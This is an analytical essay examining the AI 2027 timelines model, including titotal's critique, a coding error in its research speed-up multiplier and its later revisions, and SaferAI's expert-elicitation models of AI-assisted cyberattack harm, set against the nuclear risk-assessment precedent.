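The median arrival date was 2028 with Lifland's estimates and 2032 with FutureSearch's. Both used the same method, so the four-year difference comes from their judgments about gaps that nobody has measured. *Timelines Forecast* presents a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, but titotal found that the program doesn't use it. Instead, each forecaster entered a range of dates for reaching a score of 1.5. Lifland replied that the fit had informed those ranges, and he changed the write-up to make this clear.

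The fit could not have determined the date, because it assumes that scores will level off at about 2.0. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the curve had almost levelled off already. Lifland reasonably replied that people have already written solutions that score 1.0, about twice titotal's ceiling. But this means that the model's ceiling of 2.0 came from knowledge about the tasks rather than from the trend.

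*Comments on AI 2027*, a forum post, objects to the whole approach. It argues that people have a poor sense of which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps once AI systems have crossed the old ones. One reply was that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from real work. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* warns that it is hard to consider everything when working within a model. The forecasters adjusted for what their models left out, which moved all three medians later, to 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch.

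### A horizon that becomes infinite

The write-up describes the faster curve in a single sentence, without an equation. titotal worked out what it implies. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after that takes 10% less time, n doublings take

t = 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months.

However many doublings there are, the total never exceeds 45 months. Solving for n and doubling the starting horizon that many times gives

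horizon = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58).

The exponent is ln 2 / ln 0.9. For a long time the curve looks unremarkable:

| Months of progress | 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes |
| 15 | 3.6 hours |
| 30 | 2 months |
| 40 | 237 years |
| 44 | 9 million years |
| 45 | infinite |

After 45 months the formula gives complex numbers, which can't be lengths of time. The curve could still be usable, because a formula can be a good approximation over a limited range, and the program stops once the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder.

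titotal had a more serious objection. The date at which the horizon becomes infinite is the first doubling time divided by the 10% reduction, 4.5 / 0.1, and the starting horizon doesn't appear in it. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026. (The median did move, to 2035, because the simulations with a constant doubling time needed another 36 doublings.)

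The authors replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the starting doubling time. In their view, how easy a doubling is depends on how capable AI systems already are, so the whole curve should shift to the right. If each doubling takes longer than the next, going back 36 doublings from 15 minutes gives a doubling time of about 16 years at 15 nanoseconds. The horizon would then take more than 160 years to become infinite.

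This is a good answer to the nanosecond example, because the two starting values belong together and the Reddit user changed only one of them. But it isn't evidence that doublings get shorter, or that they do so by 10%.

### The mistake in the research speed-up

The model represents AI's help with research as a multiplier on the speed of algorithmic progress. In Lifland's version, the multiplier starts at about 1.1 in 2025, meaning research goes 10% faster than it would without AI, and rises to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. The program fills in the values in between.

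Lifland meant the *extra* speed to grow by a constant percentage, from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway to the target it should be the geometric mean of these, so the multiplier should be

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87.

The program left out the step of subtracting 1 first and adding it back afterwards. It took the geometric mean of the multipliers themselves:

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06.

The two formulas agree at both ends, so a test of the first and last values would have found nothing wrong. They differ everywhere else:

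| Progress towards the target | Intended multiplier | Multiplier in the program |
|---|---|---|
| −50% (before 2025) | 1.01 | 0.40 |
| −25% (before 2025) | 1.03 | 0.66 |
| 0% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 1.29 | 1.83 |
| 50% | 1.87 | 3.06 |
| 75% | 3.55 | 5.10 |
| 100% | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Titotal exposed the problem with the calculation shown in the first two rows. Nothing in the equations makes 2025 special, so titotal ran them backwards, a backcast that the authors had not tried. The overall pace of progress in 2022 was about 0.6, well below the pace with no help from AI. For this to be true, AI tools would have had to slow research drastically in those years, but Jurkovic's own estimate was that they had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster.

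titotal blamed an unjustified equation. Lifland later explained that the program didn't contain the equation he had intended. Readers couldn't have known this, because the write-up had almost no equations to compare the code with. The same symptom could have come from a bad assumption or a coding mistake, the distinction that Winsberg and Morrison argued over, and here only the person who chose the equation could say which it was. Writing the formula down and checking one intermediate value by hand would have caught the mistake before publication.

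The multiplier speeds up only algorithmic progress, which the model treats as half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power. If a superhuman coder is 60 months away at the 2024 pace of progress, roughly the median in the simulations, the intended formula gives an arrival time of 39 months and the faulty one gives 31. In the full model, fixing the mistake delayed the median by about 9 months.

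The faulty multiplier also changed which curve seemed to fit the past. GPT-3 had an 80% horizon of about 2 seconds and was released roughly 57 months before the simulation starts. At the 2024 pace, the constant doubling time puts a 2-second horizon 40 months before the start, which is 17 months too late, and the shrinking doubling time puts it 69 months before, about a year too early. But if the faulty multiplier slows past progress to an average of, say, 0.7, the two figures become 57 and 98 months. The constant doubling time then appears to match GPT-3's release date perfectly, because the error in the speed-up cancels the error in the growth rate.

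After the correction, the curve with shrinking doubling times fitted the historical data better than the one with a constant doubling time. Lifland admits that this was partly luck, since nobody had tested the fit in advance. He also gives the oldest systems little weight because METR measured them on a different kind of task.

### Twenty-seven months of corrections

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, mostly in response to another critic, Peter Johnson. The revision moved the median of the time-horizon method by 18 months. The largest change, which moved it by 13 months, was to allow for diminishing returns, so that each further improvement in software takes more research than the last. The original model had assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would go on improving twice as fast forever.

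Another five months came from changing how the model treats the curve. In a quarter of simulations, doubling times now shrink from the start, and most of the others switch to this pattern later, as horizons get longer. titotal saw no reason for a delayed switch. Lifland argued that long tasks depend more on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, so the case for faster growth is stronger at longer horizons.

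These changes and the correction of the coding mistake moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The authors paid Johnson and titotal $500 each. They described revisions of this size as normal in a young field and pointed out that 30% is still a serious possibility. Both points are reasonable, but a reader in April 2025 could not have known that the model's headline probability would nearly halve without any new evidence about AI.

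### What supports the faster curve?

titotal called it "crazy" that the original program fixed the 10% reduction and gave it no uncertainty. It is certainly an influential number. To reach a 10-year horizon, the curve takes 51 months of progress if each doubling is 5% shorter than the last, 37 months if it is 10% shorter and 28 months if it is 15% shorter. Yet when Lifland added uncertainty about it in May, the median moved by only one month. This is what one would expect if the new values lie on both sides of 10%, since the early and late dates roughly balance. The omission therefore hardly biased the median, but it made the forecast look more precise than it was, as fixing any uncertain input does.

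titotal also found little reason to expect this curve at all. The write-up had argued that AI companies were releasing systems sooner after training them, which made faster growth more plausible. titotal showed that this points the other way. If two systems come out 12 months apart, and the first had waited seven months for release and the second only one, the company finished training them 18 months apart. Progress was slower than the release dates suggest. Lifland agreed and removed the argument.

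Another argument was that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems easier than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. The curve implies that the first step takes about 60% as much progress as the second. titotal doubted this, partly because AI systems learn from examples and the internet has many more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones, but neither side had measurements.

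The authors now rely mainly on an argument about very capable systems. If an AI system is better than people at tasks of every length, its horizon is infinite. A horizon with a constant doubling time can't become infinite in a finite time, so the doubling time must shorten at some point. They support this with a thought experiment about human coders who work 100 times as fast as ordinary ones. Suppose an ordinary coder succeeds at a very long task 2% of the time. If the fast coders could make 100 attempts and recognise a success, they would succeed 87% of the time. This calculation assumes that the attempts fail independently. If the coders fail for the same reason every time, extra attempts won't help.

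Even if the argument is right, it shows only that growth must speed up eventually, not that the speedup starts at 15 minutes. Lifland's intuition is that the effect becomes substantial for tasks that take weeks to months, and he thinks the formula is too aggressive for shorter ones. Tasks that long are beyond METR's 16-hour limit, so nobody can currently observe the range where he expects the effect.

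The faster growth in horizons since 2024 is also weak evidence for the predicted curve. Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, wrote in December 2025 that he leaned against reading it as the start of that curve, because progress on other benchmarks had sped up at the same time, which the theory doesn't predict. He thought a more likely cause was that companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for successful attempts, and they can't keep expanding it at that rate.

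### Many curves through eleven points

titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's data, which then covered only 11 systems. The first used the AI 2027 model's formula, in which each doubling is 8.4% shorter than the last, and the second used a growth rate that rises more gently. Both matched the data about equally well, but by 2030 the first gave an infinite time horizon and the second gave one of a few months.

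To show how much room this leaves, titotal drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, and read off when they would reach each author's threshold for a superhuman coder:

| Assumption | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| The April 2025 model with Jurkovic's medians | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The 2024–25 growth rate continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
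| Growth speeds up gently | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-term trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

Lifland and his colleagues agreed with this part of the critique. The difficulty is the same as with the two aquifers, and more observations can reduce it. In its mid-2026 update, AI Futures Project still placed a somewhat easier milestone in the future, so the 20% curve has already failed at both thresholds. The April 2025 model's central curve has failed at Jurkovic's threshold, though his full range of dates extended to 2033.

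A single new system is much weaker evidence, because the doubling time it implies depends on the start date. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. The simulation starts from the 15-minute horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February. The doubling time is about seven months if counted from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release, which is close to the long-term trend, but about five months if counted from April, when the simulation began, which is close to the model's assumption.

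For some months, people compared new systems with a curve that the simulation had not produced. The curve came from a chart on the *AI 2027* website that showed horizons rising steeply. Scott Alexander, who wrote the story's text, called a version of the chart "AI 2027's prediction" when new OpenAI systems landed near the line. Lifland told titotal that the curve was only a rough illustration, and he later found that it contained a programming mistake of its own. The authors apologised, but argued that the mistake had understated their case, because the simulation's central path was lower in 2025 and the new systems would have beaten it. That may be true of the growth rate in 2025, but the two paths nearly met again by the start of 2027, so beating the lower one early on is little evidence for the date the simulation forecast.

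### Is a flawed model better than none?

titotal accepted that rough models can be a useful exercise, but objected to people making life decisions on the strength of this one. A model should have strong conceptual support or fit existing data before anyone does that, and titotal thought that this one had neither. titotal offered no replacement and recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty.

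Lifland answered that people can't avoid making such decisions. Law school, for example, requires a large investment now for benefits over a whole career. Someone who ignores AI when deciding whether to go is assuming that it won't change that career much, while avoiding all long commitments means assuming that it might do so soon. Making a plan robust to uncertainty also requires some idea of which outcomes are likely. He considered the model the least bad one available and preferred it to intuition alone.

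A commenter on titotal's article disputed the idea that any model is better than none. The economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one misled people. So did *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a paper that politicians used to justify austerity before other researchers found an error in its spreadsheet. Another commenter, Gregory Lewis, suggested using many different models, including ones in which progress stalls, and giving the AI 2027 model very little weight.

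The model's history partly supports each side. Because the code was public, outsiders could find a mistake that shifted the forecast by nine months, which nobody could have done with an unexplained hunch. But in April 2025 Lifland's overall judgment was 2030, later than the forecasts from both of his models, because he suspected that they left out more sources of delay than of speed. Corrections then moved the models' forecasts towards his judgment. Judged by his own later estimate, the explicit model's first forecast was worse than his overall judgment.

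### From brain comparisons to a new model

Earlier forecasters had no long-running trend in task length to extend, so they estimated how much computing power advanced AI would need. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report used the human brain to estimate the computation needed to train such a system, counted better algorithms as equivalent to extra computing power, and gave a median of 2050 for AI with an impact like the Industrial Revolution's. In 2023 Tom Davidson kept the brain-based requirement but added a feedback loop, in which AI automates a growing share of the research that improves it, and his central forecast was 2040. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson assumed, and updating those inputs moves his forecast to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Those growth rates were the easiest part to check, but nobody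 has yet been able to test how much computation advanced AI requires, which is the most important estimate in both forecasts.

The AI Futures Project's new model, released on the last day of 2025, uses METR's trend to estimate that requirement instead. It keeps Cotra's *effective compute*, which combines computing power with better algorithms, and estimates how much of it a system needs to reach a given horizon. It no longer uses RE-Bench. Its first milestone is the *automated coder*, which could replace a company's entire coding staff. The second stage covers the automation of "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, and the third covers what happens once AI does all the research.

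With median inputs, the new model puts the superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the old one did with shrinking doublings. The authors trace the delay to four changes:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less research speed-up before AI can do all the coding | about 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | about 1 year |
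| New estimates of other inputs, mainly horizon growth | about 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of this change came from observing that 80% horizons had grown more slowly than expected. Most of the rest came from reconsidering how AI research works. Errors in a model's structure can therefore affect a forecast more than a year of new data does, and drawing the inputs at random doesn't account for them. Still, the new date lies within Lifland's original 80% range for the time-horizon method, which ran from 2025 to 2039.

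The shape of the curve still affects the forecast. Kokotajlo's version gave a median of 2029 for the automated coder. If he replaced the shrinking doubling times with a constant one, the median moved to 2034, or to 2030 if he also used the recent rate of one doubling every four months. He trusted the model more than his intuition that the milestone could not be more than five years away.

Kokotajlo's forecast then moved back towards that intuition. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought his median for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The mid-2026 update shortened the forecasts slightly again, and the authors said that better evidence had made them somewhat more confident. Even so, AI Futures Project reports that Lifland attributed his disagreement with Kokotajlo to differences in some of the inputs and to a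 "pure vibes-level difference" about how soon progress in coding agents leads to full automation.

### Grading the story against events

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), AI Futures Project compared its scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened and found that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the 23 months from the scenario's publication to the superhuman coder would become about 35, which puts the superhuman coder in early 2028. This estimate is rough because progress speeds up over the course of the scenario, and real progress might not.

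The 65% is an average of very different results. AI companies' revenue was higher than the scenario predicted, according to a reply to a critic on the newsletter Second Thoughts, while their valuations were lower than predicted when the authors graded the scenario. The lowest grade was for *uplift*, the amount by which AI speeds up research. The authors had set its starting level too high because METR had not yet published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. According to AI Futures Project, they estimate that uplift in late 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for early 2025. Much of the low grade therefore comes from the overestimated starting level rather than from slow progress during the year.

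The authors chose the measures and graded themselves, so outside comparisons are useful. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from the research institute Epoch AI, found that forecasters in general had expected more progress on benchmarks in 2025 than occurred. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make more aggressive forecasts. Epoch AI didn't think the group as a whole should change its views much as a result. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* raised a different doubt, that success on separate coding tasks may not lead to skill at software engineering as a whole.

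The grades also test the story more than the simulation, which never predicted revenues or valuations. The simulation predicted when a superhuman coder would arrive, and that date can provide only a weak test. The original model gave a probability of about 45% that no superhuman coder would exist at the end of 2027, and the corrected model gave 70%. If none exists by then, a sceptic who had given that outcome 90% would have done better than the original model by a factor of two, and better than the corrected model by a factor of only 1.3. An earlier arrival would be much stronger evidence the other way, favouring the original model over the sceptic by 5.5 to one and the corrected model by three to one.

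## Estimating the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks

The AI 2027 model forecasts when AI systems will reach a certain level of ability. Governments and AI companies also need to know how much harm people could do with that ability. Companies usually test whether a system can do something dangerous, such as finding flaws in software, and add safeguards if its score passes a threshold. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) argues that these tests measure ability instead of harm, so a company can't tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk. The study, led from the AI risk organisation SaferAI, models nine kinds of cyberattack to estimate the harm in dollars.

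### Multiplying along a chain

Each model calculates the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack as

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success.

Murray and colleagues' most fully documented example is ransomware aimed at small and medium-sized companies, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. In their baseline, where AI gives criminals no useful help, 10 groups each make 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. The expected harm is about $102 million a year.

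The team calculated the 6.4% by dividing an attack into steps, such as getting into the network and copying files, and multiplying the chances of success at each step. If an attack has five steps and criminals have a 50% chance at each, their overall chance is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If AI raises the chance at each step to 60%, the overall chance rises to 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

Multiplying the probabilities of an attack's steps also multiplies their errors. If experts overestimate the chance of success at every step by 20%, the overall estimate is 2.5 times too high for five steps and 6.2 times too high for ten. Independent errors partly cancel, so five errors of about 20% typically combine into one of about 50%. But an expert who is too impressed by AI will probably overestimate the chance at every step.

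The steps can also depend on one another. Suppose criminals succeed at each step 80% of the time against the half of companies with weak defences, and 20% of the time against the other half. The average chance per step is still 50%, and multiplying the five averages still gives 3%. But criminals get through all five steps at 33% of the weak companies and almost none of the strong ones, so the true success rate is about 16%. If AI adds ten percentage points to the chance of success at each step for both groups, the true rate rises to about 30%. An analyst who assumes the steps are independent would underestimate the success rate without AI by a factor of five, and conclude that AI multiplies the rate by 2.5 when it actually multiplies it by 1.8.

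Murray and colleagues try to avoid this problem by asking for the chance of success at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. In the example, the right answers are 50%, 68%, 76%, 79% and 80%. They rise because an attacker who has got through several steps is probably inside a weak company. Multiplying them gives the correct 16%. The method is sound, but few people could estimate these numbers by intuition.

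The team treats the other factors as independent, which SaferAI's blog post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* lists as a limitation. If attacks become more profitable, more criminals will attempt them, and companies that lose a lot of money will improve their defences. Suppose the number of attacks and the loss per attack are each equally likely to be 1 or 3 units. The expected harm is 4 if they are unrelated, 5 if they rise together and 3 if one rises when the other falls.

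### From a test score to a probability

The baseline figures come from police, government agencies, security companies and news reports. These data are poor because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. Murray and colleagues found estimates of the average ransom payment in 2024 and early 2025 ranging from about $550,000 to $2.73 million.

There are no comparable records of how much AI helps criminals, so the team started with two tests of AI systems. Cybench has 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. Experts then linked test scores to real attacks by estimating, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to get into a small company's network if the group had an AI system that could solve every test task up to a given difficulty.

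Suppose an expert puts that chance at 35% without AI, 40% with a system that solves only the easiest task, 55% with one that solves tasks of medium difficulty and 75% with one that solves the hardest. A new system that solves the medium-difficulty tasks then raises the chance from 35% to 55%. If nothing else changes, expected harm rises by 57%.

However, real systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. In the best BountyBench result the team knew of, a system had solved five tasks, which they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. These ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the team treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, and the other three it solved were much harder. Murray and colleagues admit that this procedure is imperfect, and an error in it affects every estimate based on that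 test. Several of the nine attacks also depend on skill at deceiving people, which neither test measures.

### Nine experts and five simulated ones

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They made their estimates separately, discussed them in an online workshop and then estimated again. Each expert gave 50 sets of estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty. Each set included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The process took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for the ransomware scenario alone.

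For the other eight scenarios, the team used simulated experts, prompting the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists. They also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the human experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the probabilities and quantities were multiplied together, the humans' estimates of the increase in harm were in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts'. This comparison can't show which group was right, because nobody has measured the true values.

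Murray and colleagues drew values at random from the experts' ranges and multiplied them, 100,000 times. With the AI systems of late 2025, the simulated experts' estimates for ransomware had this spread:

| | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 3.7 | 58 | 16 |
| Attempts per group per year | 71 | 588 | 8 |
| Chance of success | 0.4% | 15% | 34 |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.28 million | $1.8 million | 7 |
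| Total yearly harm | $8.8 million | $1,750 million | 199 |

The most likely total was $103 million. For a hypothetical AI system that could solve everything in both tests, it was $196 million. That difference is small compared with the 199-fold spread.

Even this spread may be too narrow. If errors in the first four rows are independent, their ratios should combine to about 200, close to the ratio for the total. If the four errors were fully correlated, as they might be for someone who overrates AI, the ratios would combine to nearly 30,000. The team reduces this problem by taking all the values in each draw from one expert, but that doesn't help if every expert makes the same mistake.

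In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated harm was higher with late-2025 AI than without it. It was lower for espionage and for ransomware aimed at large companies. One reason was that the simulated experts thought unreliable AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way. Another seems to be an accident of the method. For quantities, the program calculates an average as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

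Suppose the baseline for some quantity has a most likely value of 100 and a range of 50 to 1,000, which gives an average of 242. A simulated expert then raises the most likely value to 110 but gives a range of only 80 to 150. The average falls to 112, so AI seems to halve the harm even though the expert expected AI to help attackers. Murray and colleagues noticed that the simulated experts often narrowed skewed ranges like this.

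### Asking for the total directly

A critic who commented on SaferAI's post would rather ask experts for the total yearly harm, because experts can take into account how criminals and defenders will react, which the chain of multiplications leaves out. The critic also warned that if experts agree about each step but disagree about the total, their disagreement doesn't show up in the model. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and may each imagine a different attack when asked a broad one. It also cited older studies in which breaking up a question gave better estimates, but conceded that they might not apply to cyberattacks.

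In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) used both a step-by-step model and direct estimates of the risk. A worm is a malicious program that spreads by itself from computer to computer. They estimate that the NotPetya worm of 2017 caused about $10 billion in damage. They surveyed 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and experienced forecasters at a time, and asked them to suppose that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to overcome the main technical obstacle to building such a worm. The step-by-step model implied that expected damage would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The direct estimates were three to five times as high.

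The step-by-step and direct estimates agree on the rough size of the risk, which gives some reassurance about the model's structure. This agreement is not independent confirmation, because the respondents had read a draft of the report before answering. They also disagreed widely about some parts of the model, such as how willing governments would be to release a worm.

### What could test the estimates

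The most obvious test is to compare the estimates with past incidents. The ransomware baseline implies that a ten-person group collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. For the roughly 3,000 people who the team thinks do this work, the total would be about $600 million, compared with a reported $813 million worldwide in 2024. The match is encouraging, but 100 attempts with a 12.8% success rate would give the same total as 200 attempts with a 6.4% rate. As with the two aquifers, we can't tell from the total which combination is right. The check also covers only the baseline without AI assistance. SaferAI has not yet tested its models against real incident data.

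Insurers are starting to publish relevant figures. The cyber insurance company Resilience (2026) reported no losses in the first half of 2026 from what it calls AI-specific attacks, such as hijacking a company's own AI agents. This is little evidence against Murray's models, which cover criminals using AI for familiar attacks. Attacks that exploited human error, such as deceptive emails, caused 85% of Resilience's losses, up from 18% in the same period of 2024, and the company credits AI with making them more effective. But a share can also rise because other losses fall, and the share of losses through suppliers had dropped from 34% to 2% in a year. Ransomware made up 5.8% of claims and 73% of losses, so a few large claims could change these percentages substantially. Coalition's *Risk Intelligence Briefing* (2026) draws on a larger set of claims, from more than 110,000 policyholders.

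Companies that model cyber losses already use incidents in this way. Mican explains in *What recent cyber incidents really taught us about cyber catastrophe risk* that Moody's compares its models with reported events and recalibrates them. Validating the recalibrated models then requires new events.

Researchers could also run controlled trials, in which people attempt the same step with and without AI. Murray and colleagues agree that this would be better evidence than expert opinion, but it is expensive, and nobody can stage a realistic trial with a government's best hackers. Trials also need many participants to detect small effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60%, researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group, but a rise of that size at each of five steps would multiply successful attacks by about 2.5. Trials also can't measure the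 effect of AI systems that don't exist yet.

Forecasts of events in the next year or two provide a third test, if they are worded so that they can be scored. Halstead and Righetti asked about worm attacks in 2026, but only on the assumption that AI stopped improving or reached the specified ability. If neither happens, nobody can score the answers. They also asked when AI would reach that ability, and the median answer was 2031 among the experts and 2029 among the forecasters. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos was much better at exploiting software flaws than earlier systems.

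### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem with reactor meltdowns, which are too rare for anyone to estimate their probability by counting past cases. According to SaferAI's post, regulators had relied on the argument that physical barriers would contain any accident, until experts recognised in 1966 that a melting core could breach them. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic attempt to calculate the chance of an accident from the chances of smaller failures, although one adviser had questioned whether to undertake such a study before they really knew how.

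Critics disputed the study's probabilities, and the commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. The study was still useful because it found that apparently minor failures contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic ones regulators had concentrated on. The accident at Three Mile Island that same year began with minor failures of this kind. The commission later adopted a benchmark of less than one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

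Operating experience can test such a number, but only slowly. If 100 reactors run for 30 years at exactly that rate, the chance of no core damage is 74%. If the true rate is ten times as high, the chance is only 5%, so a clean record would be good evidence against it. If the true rate is twice as high, the chance is 55%, so a clean record would be very weak evidence against it. Engineers can estimate failure rates for parts such as pumps and valves more quickly, because these fail often enough to provide data.

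*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier pilot study, cites a precedent in nuclear regulators, who also use expert panels. The comparison has limits because criminals adapt to new defences, whereas a valve doesn't change its behaviour when engineers improve the plant. But ransomware is so common that analysts could test a model of it within a year if victims and insurers shared their data. A model of a rare worm attack is closer to the nuclear case, but its parts lack records like those kept for nuclear plant components.

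### What a regulator could ask for

Defenders of these models argue that they are useful for comparing safeguards even if their totals are wrong, because the error cancels, as an error in the fatality rate did when CovidSim compared policies. The error cancels only if each safeguard affects all criminals equally, but Halstead and Righetti's respondents expected skilled attackers to get around safeguards. Suppose a safeguard stops 70% of unskilled criminals and 10% of skilled ones. It prevents 58% of the harm if unskilled criminals cause 80% of it, but only 22% if they cause 20%.

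Another argument for explicit models is that they reveal their assumptions. Murray and colleagues assume that defences stay the same as AI improves, and a reader can see that and object to it. For example, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, points out that an AI system that finds flaws can help defenders fix them. Critics can reply that officials may quote a dollar figure without its assumptions or range. Halstead and Righetti consider rough numbers with wide ranges better than intuition alone, which is reasonable if people who use the numbers also report the ranges.

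As in the FDA's guidance on medical devices, the evidence a regulator asks for should depend on the decision the model informs. If an AI company uses a model to choose which abilities to test next, publishing the inputs and the reasons for them may be enough, because a mistake wastes only some testing. Halstead and Righetti's estimates are good enough to support their advice that companies should test for the ability to build worms.

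A company that uses a model to choose between safeguards should show that its choice stays the same if the steps of an attack depend on one another, if attackers adapt, or if the mix of attackers changes. The regulator could also ask for the results of tests in which skilled people try to defeat each safeguard.

A company might also justify releasing an AI system by citing a risk model that puts the expected harm below some limit. The regulator should then ask for controlled trials of the steps that affect the result most, a comparison with incidents that the modellers did not use to set the inputs, and a record of how earlier forecasts turned out. Neither SaferAI's models nor the worm model has all this evidence, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. The regulator would also have to specify which number the limit applies to. If the limit for ransomware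 were $500 million a year, the simulated experts' most likely estimate for late-2025 AI would be well below it, but their 95th percentile would be more than three times the limit.
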